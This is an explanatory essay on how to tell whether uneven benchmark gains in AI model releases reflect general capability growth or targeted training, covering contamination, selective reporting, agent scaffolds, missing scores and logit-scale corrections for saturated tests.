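# What the Pattern of Benchmark Gains Shows About Generalization in AI Models

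## Why uneven gains might reveal targeted training

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a fixed set of problems and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run each new model on many benchmarks and publish the results at release, usually beside those of its predecessor. Most of the scores go up, but by different amounts. The sizes of these gains are often the only evidence readers have for judging whether the model has become more capable in general or its developer trained it for these particular tests.

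In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as test data and a metric that a research community takes to represent a task or ability and uses to compare methods. The metric turns a model's successes and failures into one number, usually the percentage of problems solved. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of AI evaluation, applies this definition to current models and specifies that the test data must be distinct from the training data.

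Contest organizers used to be able to keep training data and test data apart. From the 1980s, IBM and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, promoted contests in speech recognition and machine translation in which everyone trained on the same public data and a referee did the scoring. Language models, however, train on large parts of the internet. Evaluators neither know nor control what data a model was trained on, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

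A benchmark suite is a set of tests whose scores people read together. A score matrix shows those scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A gain is how much higher a model scores on one benchmark than a stated baseline model, normally the one it replaces. The following is a small part of the score matrix in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, with the gains added (scores in percent, gains in percentage points).

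| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench | DeepSWE v1.1 | GPQA Diamond | LifeSciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (baseline) | 37.3 | 18.1 | 72.7 | 94.6 | 59.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 41.4 | 74.1 | 96.0 | 60.3 |
| Gain | 20.6 | 23.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The five gains average 9.4 points, and two of them account for 93% of the total. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was near saturation, meaning that scores had little room left to rise. DeepSWE, a coding test, and LifeSciBench, a life sciences test, had much more room. The full table includes many more benchmarks, and a different five would show a different pattern.

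In ordinary machine learning, generalization means getting the right answer on examples that were not in the training data. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls this system-centric generalization and distinguishes it from a stricter notion, developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations that are new to both the system and its developers. For example, a developer might study a command-line benchmark, write ten thousand new exercises in the same style and train a model on them. If the model then solves the test problems, it generalizes in the system-centric sense because it was not trained on them, but not in the developer-aware sense because the developer prepared it for that kind of problem. The stricter notion is the useful one for judging a release. By that standard, a gain generalizes if it extends to tasks for which the developer did not prepare the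 model.

Adding more tests does not by itself solve the problem. Chollet observes that developers know in advance what a published test suite contains and can prepare for all of it, whereas human intelligence tests rest on the assumption that people have not practiced.

### Three explanations of a rise

Scores across a suite of benchmarks may rise together because one underlying ability improved. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls a world where AI improves this way "deep". In that world, developers can only raise the one ability, which makes the model better at everything. Early large language models fit this description fairly well, since training on loosely filtered web text was enough for them to beat specialized systems at one language task after another.

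Targeted optimization is training, tuning or selection aimed at raising scores on particular benchmarks, and the gains may not extend beyond them. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) examined several models that developers had further trained on records of software agents fixing reported bugs, the task in the coding benchmark SWE-bench. One model, Skywork-SWE, scored 38.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 7.0% for its base model. Shibaev and colleagues also tested it on three other coding tasks from Django, the software project that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the version in common use. It gained 4.7 points on one task and lost 2.5 and 5.6 on the others. It also lost 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

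The remaining explanation is that the developer trained many abilities separately at the same time. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world, in which abilities are unrelated, each needs its own work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. An older example is AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Anthropic's Claude models offer a more recent hint. Anthropic concentrated on coding work that a model carries out over many steps on its own, and the models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as only a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since developers could be buying specialized training data for every field while that data also helps in other fields.

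Real releases probably mix all three. A developer can enlarge the base model, add training exercises for a dozen professions, and tune for two prominent leaderboards within the same six months.

### What counts as targeting

People use the word "targeted" for several practices, and a buyer should expect different things from each.

Contamination is the presence of exact or near-exact copies of test questions or answers in training data, and it can be accidental. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had been reporting its score on that benchmark, and has since corrected the error. Some developers look for such overlap themselves. *Scaling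 Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Checks on wording alone can miss most training items that pose a test problem in different words. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried the standard filters on such items, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

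Benchmark-adjacent data imitates a benchmark's questions without containing them, so a search for duplicates will miss it, and a developer may use it in good faith. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) discusses its effect as "training on the test task". Models have had different amounts of preparation for any given test, and the paper suggests that this may be why benchmarks of similar skills rank the same models differently. The paper, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares this to an exam in which the weaker student has "crammed better for the test", and recommends giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

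Honest specialization is meant to improve a model at a kind of work, while the other practices are meant to improve its score on a test. OpenAI credits part of Astra's progress to "targeted training for professional environments", and lists AutomationBench, where Astra gained 23.3 points, among the professional benchmarks. If that training worked as OpenAI intended, Astra should also do better on customers' own office tasks, including ones that resemble nothing in AutomationBench. The training data might look much like benchmark-adjacent data, but the difference is in transfer, meaning whether performance also improves on other tasks in the field.

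Selective reporting changes only what the public sees of a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents a method for placing many benchmarks on one scale, mentions it alongside heavy optimization as a way to get impressive results without a matching rise in general capability. Selective reporting need not involve bad faith. Shibaev and colleagues note that the document accompanying GPT-5 gave results on two coding benchmarks and the technical report on Qwen3, a Chinese model family, gave results on four. They attribute this to limited time and the wish for a readable report. Selective reporting can still have a large effect on the pattern of gains, because leaving out benchmarks where scores stayed flat makes uneven progress look even.

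### Comparing likelihoods

Suppose two invented models each improve by 5 points on average over four tests. Model A gains 5 points on every test. Model B gains 20 on one and nothing on the other three. Most people would suspect Model B of targeted training, and the suspicion has a standard justification in the law of likelihood. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states it, evidence supports one hypothesis over another if and only if the evidence is more probable under that hypothesis, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is:

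likelihood ratio = P(pattern of gains | broad growth) / P(pattern of gains | rival explanation)

The vertical bar means "supposing that". A pattern of gains is therefore evidence for broad growth only to the extent that it is more probable under broad growth than under the rival explanations.

For a rough calculation, suppose broad growth means an expected gain of 5 points on each test, while targeting means an expected gain of 20 points on one of the four, each equally likely to be the target, and 0 on the rest. Suppose also that chance and the quirks of each test scatter every gain around its expected value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The probability of a pattern then depends on the sum of its squared differences from the expected gains. Under broad growth, Model B's differences are 15, 5, 5 and 5 points, and their squares add up to 300. Dividing by twice the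 variance, which is 50, gives 6, so Model B's pattern is e⁶, or about 400, times less probable than a perfect fit. Under targeting, the pattern fits perfectly, but there was only a one in four chance that the developer picked that test. Model B's pattern therefore favors targeting by about 100 to 1. The same arithmetic for Model A favors broad growth by about 400 to 1.

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. With a scatter of 10 points instead of 5, the ratio of 400 falls to about 4.5 and the ratio of 100 to about 1.2, which is almost no evidence. The expected gain of 20 was also chosen to fit the result after it was known. If targeting could have produced any gain from 0 to 40 points with equal probability, the ratio against Model B drops from 100 to about 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strict school of statisticians who would refuse to compute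 a ratio here, because "the developer targeted some tests" is a vague hypothesis that assigns no exact probabilities. It adds that the classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects the law itself. Someone who accepts the law can still take the strict school's objection seriously. The strength of the evidence depends on how much gains scatter in ordinary releases and how large they become under known targeting, and both need to be measured.

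Considering the other explanations reveals two further weaknesses that better measurements would not remove. If Model A's developer had trained it separately for each of the four tests, with an expected gain of 5 points on each, its even gains would be exactly as probable as under broad growth. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the gains would not favor either explanation. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion about real data: "To a first approximation, benchmark scores look the same in both worlds."

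How much this should worry anyone is debatable. Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own work, which is that developers may simply aim to include every common task in the training data, and that a model with shallow generalization can still be useful. That seems right for customers whose tasks are included. But Epoch AI writes that in the contingent world every point on every benchmark "must be paid for", so the objection is less comforting for customers with unusual tasks or for anyone forecasting progress.

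Uniform gains are even weaker evidence of generalization when the tests resemble one another. Shibaev and colleagues count five of the eight coding-related results in the announcement of the Qwen3-Coder model as measuring the same kind of bug-fixing as SWE-bench. A developer who targeted that skill would see all five scores rise. Raji and colleagues argue more broadly that benchmarks treated as general tend to be built from whatever tasks were easily available to their makers, without any theory of the ability being measured. A rise across such a collection is evidence of improvement on other tasks only to the extent that the collection is varied.

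Model B's gains could be uneven even without targeting. Suppose its developer found a better way to train models for long jobs at the command line, and only one of the four tests involves such jobs. The expected gains are again 20, 0, 0 and 0, the same as under targeting, so the ratio between the two explanations is again 1. But the better training would give the model a skill that people can use, while targeting might only raise its score. Broad improvement can also produce uneven gains, because some tests depend more than others on the abilities that improved. Astra's gains of 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 on DeepSWE are compatible with any of these explanations.

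Someone judging a release can deal with these difficulties in order. They first choose a baseline, gather comparable scores, and put the gains on one scale, so that a small gain on a benchmark near its ceiling is not mistaken for a lack of improvement. They then estimate what the benchmarks measure in common, usually with factor analysis, and judge how much they can infer from that common factor about any single gain. After that, they can test whether one model's gains are unusually uneven and compare them with the gains of models whose training target is known. The next step is to run tests that the developer could not have prepared for, which can separate explanations that fit the original scores equally well. Finally, they check whether the gains held up once other people used the model.

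## Choosing the baseline, the benchmarks and the scores to compare

The choice of baseline can change the pattern of gains. Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one. This comparison helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but the two models often differ in size, training data, training methods and age, any of which could account for a gain.

The time between two models' releases can by itself make gains uneven across benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a line through scores by release date on each of five benchmarks, using 19 models. Scores rose by about 9 points a year on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and by about 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition problems. A developer who kept pace with the field for a year would therefore have gained almost four times as much on MATH as on MMLU.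 Those rates describe older models and can't be used to judge a release today, but scores on current benchmarks probably rise at different rates too.

A rival model released at about the same time is a baseline without this problem. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a leaderboard on which the company Artificial Analysis tests every model in the same way. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' general level. Zhu suggests that buyers choosing between current models compare only those from the same release window. However, a lead over a rival may reflect the rival's weakness. If a new model leads by 10 points in coding and 2 in science, its developer may have concentrated on coding, or the rival's developer may have neglected it.

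The rival's gains are worth comparing as well as its scores. Suppose a new model gains 20 points in coding and 5 in science over its predecessor, while a rival gains 18 and 6 over its own predecessor in the same period. Most of the unevenness is then common to the field or comes from the tests, so it is weak evidence of what either developer did.

The best baseline for claims about what caused a change in scores is the same base model before further training, as in the previous section's comparison of Skywork-SWE with its base model. The gain on SWE-bench and the losses elsewhere must have come from the further training or from chance. The comparison cannot show which part of the training was responsible, and outsiders can make such a comparison only if the developer publishes both models.

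### Near and distant relatives

The comparison should include benchmarks that are closely, moderately and distantly related to the skill that is supposed to have improved. If a developer reports progress at fixing bugs in large software projects, the closely related benchmarks are bug-fixing tests built from other projects or in other programming languages. Tests of writing short, self-contained programs are moderately related, and chemistry questions are distantly related. Training that only raises one score should have little effect even on the closely related benchmarks. A real improvement in bug fixing should raise scores on those and perhaps on the moderately related ones, while a broad improvement in ability should also raise scores on the distantly related ones.

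Developers' labels are a poor guide to these distances. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that only 53.7% of release announcements presented LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as a test of coding. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of work by agents. Tests of "general" knowledge can also be narrower than they sound. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, so a model trained mainly on mathematics could improve its score without knowing more about any other subject.

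Benchmarks in different categories often rank models similarly, even when the categories are accurate. Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Models that do well on one test usually do well on most others, so we should expect some gain even on dissimilar tests. A large gain on one test with none on closely related tests is more informative.

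### How developers' choices shape the pattern

Readers of a release announcement see only the benchmarks that the developer picked. Baack and colleagues recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 11 prominent developers' 139 model releases in 2025. They counted variants of a test as one benchmark and different sizes of a model as one release. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

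Developers probably publish more evidence than these figures suggest. Baack and colleagues left out technical reports and model cards, which often have longer tables of results. Their sample also includes models that generate images, audio or video, which are unlikely to be tested on the same benchmarks as a coding model. Still, someone who relies on announcements will often find that two models have hardly any benchmarks in common.

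If a developer runs many benchmarks and publishes only the better half of the results, its model will look both more improved and more evenly improved than it is. For example, if the gains follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5, the published gains will average about 9 points with a standard deviation of about 3. A developer that instead published two standout results alongside a few standard tests would make its model look more specialized than it is.

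The scores that developers do publish may be accurate. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of science questions, with its own independent runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. But this is only one well-known benchmark, and its main version has only 198 questions, so a difference of a few points could easily go undetected.

Evaluators can avoid selection bias by choosing the benchmarks before seeing any results, as the US government did when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. Suppose a model has not improved and its measured gains are random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A benchmark chosen in advance then has about a 2% chance of showing a gain of 10 points or more. If evaluators instead choose from 20 independent benchmarks after seeing the results, the chance that at least one shows such a gain is about 37%.

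The same applies to the analysis. Before collecting the data, Zhu wrote down rules for including benchmarks and models, along with four predictions. One prediction was that correcting for release date would reduce a measure of how much the benchmarks have in common by at least 15 percentage points. The reduction was 14.9 points. Counting each model once, instead of once for every reasoning setting, would have made it 24.1 points, and the prediction would have held. Zhu kept to the original rule and reported that the prediction had failed. Without the written plan, readers could not have known whether Zhu had tried both methods and reported the one that gave the better result.

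Even with a fixed suite, developers can prepare for public tests, and an evaluator can choose a poor suite. When nobody has committed to a suite, the next best option is to use results from organizations that publish every outcome. Epoch AI uses such results to offset cherry-picking in its Capabilities Index, a combined score that includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

### When two scores are not comparable

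Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different tests. The differences are largest for agents, which work through a task in many steps. An agent consists of a model and software, often called a scaffold or harness, that gives the model instructions and tools and controls what happens after each step.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three kinds of agent software on GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. One kind alternated between thinking and acting, one wrote a complete plan before starting, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions varied by 28 percentage points depending on the software, which is more than any of the five GPT-6 Astra gains in the previous section.

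The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software fault interrupted. Counting those as failures lowers it to 14 points, which is still more than most of Astra's gains. The simplest agent also had different web tools from the other two, and Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points on the same questions, so no standard correction would work for every model.

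Other tests differ on which models are most sensitive. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long software projects, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% with one kind of agent software and 32.2% with another, while weaker models' scores changed by 3 to 10 points. Starace had also predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive, but the results did not support this.

Running both models with the same software may still favor one of them. In *AgencyBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 57.4 to 50.8 with the benchmark's own software, but Claude won 71.3 to 53.5 with Anthropic's software. These results come from only ten scenarios, but a difference of that size is a good reason to run both models with at least two kinds of software and check whether the gain holds with each. Equal scores can also hide differences in which tasks a model solves. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026),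 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two kinds of software, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, and the token budget limits how much text it can produce along the way. Comparing a new model at maximum effort with an old one at medium effort mixes the effect of the model with that of the setting. The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, its expected score is 40% with one attempt per problem, but 87% if the evaluator allows four independent attempts and counts a problem as solved when any of them succeeds.

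Prompts seem to matter less on simple question-and-answer tests than they once did. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI reports that one open model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and sampling temperatures, which control the randomness of answers. The test has so few questions that chance alone could explain the variation.

The service through which an evaluator reaches a model can have a larger effect. Epoch AI found providers that cut answers short, returned errors or enforced lower token limits than they advertised. One provider did not receive the reasoning setting Epoch AI chose, so the same model performed equally well at low, medium and high effort. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has reported a 23-point difference between its own programming interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with simulated customers. A difference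 that large could create or erase almost any gain in a typical announcement.

Hardware limits are easy to overlook, but they can change a benchmark score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model with the same agent software scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than under strict limits. Some approaches needed more memory than the strict limits allowed. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic coding leaderboards unless the setups are documented and matched. By that standard, Astra's 1.4-point gain on DeepSWE means very little on its own.

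The scoring rule can change how entries rank on a benchmark. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) recalculated a leaderboard for making programs run faster, using the same submitted code but capping the penalty for the worst results. This reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs of entries.

### Missing scores

Many of the scores an evaluator wants to compare are not available. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but found scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs.

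How much harm a missing score does depends on why it is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) applies to AI evaluation. Scores are missing completely at random if, for example, a service was overloaded. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on information the analyst has, such as a model's release date. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as when a developer withholds a poor result. Correcting for this last case requires assumptions about what developers leave out, and analysts cannot confirm those assumptions from the published scores alone.

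Release dates explain some of the missing scores. Krakauer had MMLU scores for 77% of 39 models but SWE-bench Verified scores for only 21%, because evaluators had stopped running some old tests on new models, and newer tests did not exist when the older models came out. Lesser-known models also have more missing scores because evaluators test them less.

One way to handle missing scores is to estimate them, which statisticians call imputation. Nearest-neighbor imputation finds the models with the most similar known scores and averages their results on the missing test. Suppose a new model scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding but has no science score. Of the two most similar older models, one scored 78 in mathematics, 62 in coding and 70 in science, and the other scored 84, 58 and 74. The new model's estimated science score is the average of 70 and 74, which is 72. Another version looks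 for similar benchmarks instead of similar models.

Imputation is risky when the question is whether a model's gains are unusual. The estimate of 72 depends on the new model resembling its neighbors. If its developer had trained it narrowly on mathematics and coding, its real science score might be 60, and imputation would have hidden that evidence of targeting. Imputed scores therefore should not count as evidence for or against targeting.

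More sophisticated methods have the same weakness. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose one that reconstructs the whole table from a few underlying dimensions, and its median error was about 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to decide whether a test is worth running, but not to measure small gains, and three of the five Astra gains were under 1.5 points. They also measured the error by hiding public scores, so it may not hold for scores that developers chose to withhold. *N²* (2025) tested methods in several fields and found that nearest-neighbor methods were steadier than this kind of reconstruction when data were missing systematically.

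The alternative is to keep only well-tested models and benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos show how quickly the sample then shrinks:

| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per benchmark | Models left | Benchmarks left | Share of scores available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 188 | 316 | 7.6% |
| 15 | 8 | 84 | 133 | 23.3% |
| 15 | 12 | 61 | 81 | 36.7% |
| 15 | 16 | 53 | 53 | 47.6% |

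Zhu began with 548 combinations of model and reasoning setting, kept 421 with enough results, and had complete scores on all twelve benchmarks for only 96. Those 96 are not a random sample of the original set, because mostly advanced models had been run on the newer tests of professional work. Zhu limits the conclusions to these 96. How much gains vary among heavily tested models from large companies may not predict how much they vary at a small company.

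For judging a single release, it is usually safest to leave the gaps empty, use only benchmarks on which both models have real scores, and say how many there are. Running a few of the missing tests is better still. Whoever collects the scores should record the following for each one:

- who ran the test, when, and where the result was published
- the exact model version and its release date
- the benchmark version and the number of problems actually run
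- the agent software, tools and prompt
- the reasoning effort, token budget and sampling temperature
- the number of attempts and how they were combined
- the service provider, programming interface, and any limits on time or hardware
- the scoring rule, including whether technical failures counted as wrong answers

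## Putting gains on one scale when benchmarks saturate

GPT-6 Astra gained 1.4 percentage points over its predecessor on both DeepSWE and GPQA Diamond, but the gain on GPQA Diamond removed a much larger share of the remaining errors. The failure rate fell from 5.4% to 4.0% on GPQA Diamond, a reduction of about a quarter, and from 27.3% to 25.9% on DeepSWE, a reduction of about one twentieth.

### The logistic model of scores

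*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, puts models and benchmarks on one scale with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope of the benchmark's curve, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The logistic function σ converts any number into a score between 0% and 100% along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's tasks vary less in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a modest advance takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. Ho and colleagues estimated every C, D and α together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

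Suppose a model's capability rises from 2 to 3, and three benchmarks all have a slope of 1:

| Benchmark difficulty | Score at C = 2 | Score at C = 3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| D = 2.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| D = 5 | 5% | 12% | 7 |

The model improved uniformly, but its score rose more than three times as much on the middle test as on the others. Someone who saw only the gains might suspect the developer of targeting the middle test.

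### What logits repair and what they make worse

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and it reverses the logistic curve. Under the model, a score's logit equals α(C − D). The benchmark's difficulty D cancels out of any gain, so a gain in logits equals α times the rise in capability. All three gains in the example become exactly 1 logit.

The same conversion changes the picture of Astra's gains:

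| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench | DeepSWE v1.1 | GPQA Diamond | LifeSciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 20.6 | 23.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Gain in logits | 0.84 | 1.16 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

On the common scale, the gain on GPQA Diamond is more than four times the gain on DeepSWE. The gains on DeepSWE and LifeSciBench remain tiny even though scores on both had plenty of room to rise, so saturation cannot explain most of the unevenness.

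Near the top of the scale, logits magnify chance differences in scores as well as real gains. For a test of n independent questions, the standard error of a score in logits is about 1/√(n p(1−p)), where p is the proportion correct. With 200 questions, that is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.41 at 97%. Two more correct answers raise the score by 0.04 logits at 50% but by 0.42 at 97%. A perfect score has an infinite logit. Statisticians often avoid this by adding half a question to both the right and wrong counts, but the result then depends heavily on that half question.

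Astra's 1.4-point gain on GPQA Diamond, for example, amounts to about three of the test's 198 questions. In logits, the gain is 0.31, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.48 if the errors in the two models' scores are independent. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise because both models answer the same questions, but announcements usually give only the total scores.

The conversion corrects the size of a gain but doesn't recover the precision that a test loses near its ceiling. In the three-benchmark example, with 200 questions per test, the 1-logit gain is about five standard errors on the middle test and only two and a half on the easiest one. To deal with this, Epoch AI gives a model a separate score for a field such as mathematics only if it has results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. The same range seems sensible for comparing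 gains, and it would exclude Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond.

### Unequal slopes

Gains in logits are directly comparable only between benchmarks with the same slope. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 2.5, but one has a slope of 0.5 and the other a slope of 2. When capability rises from 2 to 3, the first score rises by 12 points and the second by 46. The gains in logits are 0.5 and 2, which still differ by a factor of four. Dividing each by the benchmark's slope gives the true capability gain of 1 in both cases, but the evaluator has to estimate the slopes from other models' scores.

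Slopes seem to differ a lot in practice. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, reran Epoch AI's analysis and found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. The ratio was about 2 when Lewis turned off a setting that pulls extreme estimates toward zero. A broad advance would therefore tend to produce larger gains on new benchmarks than on old ones, even when measured in logits.

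Lewis suggests that tasks with many steps have steeper slopes because small improvements at each step compound. For example, if a model's success rate on a single step rises 3 points, from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing 20 such steps in a row rises 31 points, from 36% to 67%. Part of Astra's gain on Terminal-Bench, where models carry out multi-step jobs at the command line, could come from this effect.

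### Floors and ceilings

The basic formula assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, which is often false. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 25%. An evaluator can allow for a floor f and a ceiling c by converting each score to (score − f)/(c − f) before taking the logit. On a four-option test, a rise from 30% to 40% is a gain of 0.44 logits without this adjustment and 1.25 with it.

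Faulty questions lower a benchmark's ceiling, which is the score a perfect model would get. If the answer key is wrong for 15% of the questions, the ceiling is about 85%. A rise from 80% to 83% is then a gain of 0.95 logits after adjusting for the ceiling, compared with 0.20 before. If the ceiling is really 90%, the adjusted gain is only 0.39 logits. Near the top of a test, an error of a few points in the estimated ceiling can affect the adjusted gain more than the size of the raw gain does.

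Past estimates of ceilings have missed by more than that. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores through 2025 and obtained a ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond, which both Astra and its predecessor have since passed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed that 10% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had errors. Epoch AI meant this figure to be cautious, since it then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors may have been harmless, so the old ceiling may have been higher than 58%.

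In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much such faults can distort scores by asking physicists to review problems from six benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the physicists repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 50.5% to 78.1%. The gap between the two models shrank from 10.5 to 9.2 percentage points but grew from 0.43 to 0.65 logits.

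GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose even more, from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this is weaker evidence. The number of questions fell from 202 to 116, and the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. Removing such questions would raise the model's score even if they were no worse than the rest.

Grading errors can also lower the maximum achievable score more for some models than for others, in which case no single ceiling for the whole benchmark can correct the scores. On PHYBench, another of the six benchmarks, an automatic grader rejected correct answers written in a different algebraic form from the reference solution, such as P/(3√6) instead of √6P/18. Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5%. After the grading was corrected and 13 of the 100 questions were removed, both scored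 about 90%.

Wrong answer keys can reveal contamination. Land and Daniel M. (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for labeling errors using item response theory, which applies a formula like the one above to individual questions. Of the 200 labels their method rated most suspicious, 95% were faulty. One leading reward model, a type of model that grades other models' answers during training, agreed with the faulty labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Daniel M. consider this consistent with contamination or heavy optimization for the benchmark.

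The highest score a model can reach on a test may be well below perfect even if every question is sound. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some prompts do not contain enough information to determine the desired answer, so no model can be fully reliable on them. On most writing benchmarks and some question-answering benchmarks, the best models' scores are close together and well below the maximum. On saturated mathematics benchmarks, the best scores are nearly perfect. This pattern fits the argument, although scores that have stopped rising may rise again when developers find better methods.

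### Very hard tests and gaps in difficulty

Very low scores make it hard to estimate a benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. For example, if a model with a capability of 2 scores about 2%, the benchmark could have a difficulty of 6 and a slope of 1, or a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 2. A later model with a capability of 4 would score 12% in the first case and 50% in the second. An evaluator who had assumed the first case would see a score 38 points higher than predicted and might wrongly attribute the difference to targeted training.

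Questions also vary in difficulty within a benchmark. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as a sample of difficulties in which every question has equal weight. It estimates the difficulty of each question in 25 popular benchmarks from the results of at least 12 models and rescales the estimates to run from 0 to 1.

The mix of easy and hard questions can make gains uneven across benchmarks, even within one subject. If a model improves by 20 points on hard questions and not at all on easy ones, it gains 16 points on a test with 80% hard questions and 4 points on a test with 20%. Sun and colleagues derive a limit on this distortion. They measure how far, on average, a benchmark's questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to be evenly spread. For MATH-500, a shorter version of the MATH benchmark, the distance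 is 0.164 of the scale. The gain on the benchmark can differ from the gain on an evenly spread test by at most this distance times the fastest rate at which the gain changes with difficulty. If a model's gain changes by no more than 5 points per tenth of the scale, the distortion on MATH-500 is at most about 8 points.

Gaps in difficulty between a benchmark's questions can hide an improvement. Suppose a model improves only on questions within a certain range of difficulty. If that range is no wider than the largest gap, it may contain none of the benchmark's questions. Sun and colleagues prove that a statistical test will then report an improvement no more often than it would if nothing had changed, however many times the evaluator repeats the benchmark. If the range is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one question, and enough repetition will reveal the improvement.

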